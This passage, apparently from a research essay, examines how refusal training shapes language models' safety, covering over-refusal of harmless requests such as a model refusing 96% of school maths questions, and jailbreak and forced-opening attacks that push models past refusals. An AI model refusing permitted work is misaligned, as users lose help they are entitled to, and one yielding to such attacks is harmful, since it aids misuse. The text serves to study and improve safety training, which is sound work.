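Reasoning first reduced false refusals and made the simpler attacks less successful, but did little against WildJailbreak. The reduction in false refusals may be overstated, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a model that reasons first may word its refusals differently.

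Nguyen and colleagues also compared the strength of the refusal direction across the layers of Llama and Qwen. After ordinary training, it was strongest in the later middle layers, while after training with reasoning it rose gradually through the network. The gradual rise spreads refusal over layers, not over the tokens of an answer.

A full experiment could train three models on the same requests and reasons, with the refusals arranged differently for each. The first model's examples would start with the refusal, the second's would start with the reasons, and the third's would follow the human order of a varied preface, a refusal, a reason and an alternative. A fourth model, trained on safety recovery examples, would show how much recoverability is possible for a model of that size.

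The harmless training examples matter as much as the refusals. If every answer that opens by describing a danger ends in a refusal, the model can learn that description as its new formula for refusing. Some harmless answers should therefore open with a similar warning and then help the user. The choice of harmless examples can have a large effect. When Xue and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with about 22,000 general harmless examples, it refused 96% of school mathematics questions. With only 248 harmless examples built from the harmful training requests, it refused 1%, but attacks on one test set succeeded 8% of the time, up from 1%.

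To find the commitment point, researchers could cut each answer off after each of its first 50 tokens and sample 100 continuations from each cut. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same kind of resampling on the opening sentences of reasoning. With 200 requests, this would take a million continuations per model. Even if all 100 continuations from a cut were refusals, the chance of compliance from that point could still be 3%.

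Many of the requests should be borderline, because a clearly harmful request may determine the outcome before the first token, however the model was trained. A judge would also have to read each answer to see what help it gives, since a refusal that consists only of reasons contains no stock phrase to search for.

Testing recoverability requires forced openings of different lengths, from about five tokens to several hundred. Researchers should also place the same harmful text after a few sentences of reasons, because a reasons-first model might differ most there. They should force the beginnings of harmless answers too, to find out whether a model that stops more often is recovering from harmful text or just stops more often whatever the text.

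If the argument from human refusals is right, the reasons-first model should commit later and recover more often than the refusal-first model. If its first reason merely replaces the stock refusal phrase, both models should commit within their first few words, and a short harmful opening should defeat both about equally often. The reasons-first model could also commit later without recovering more often, which would make its answers less predictable and no safer.

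A large gain in recoverability is unlikely on the existing evidence, because neither kind of training answer starts with harmful text and then switches to a refusal. The commitment point is harder to predict, especially for borderline requests. Kim and Kim have released their code, and their main models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so another team could test this without much compute.
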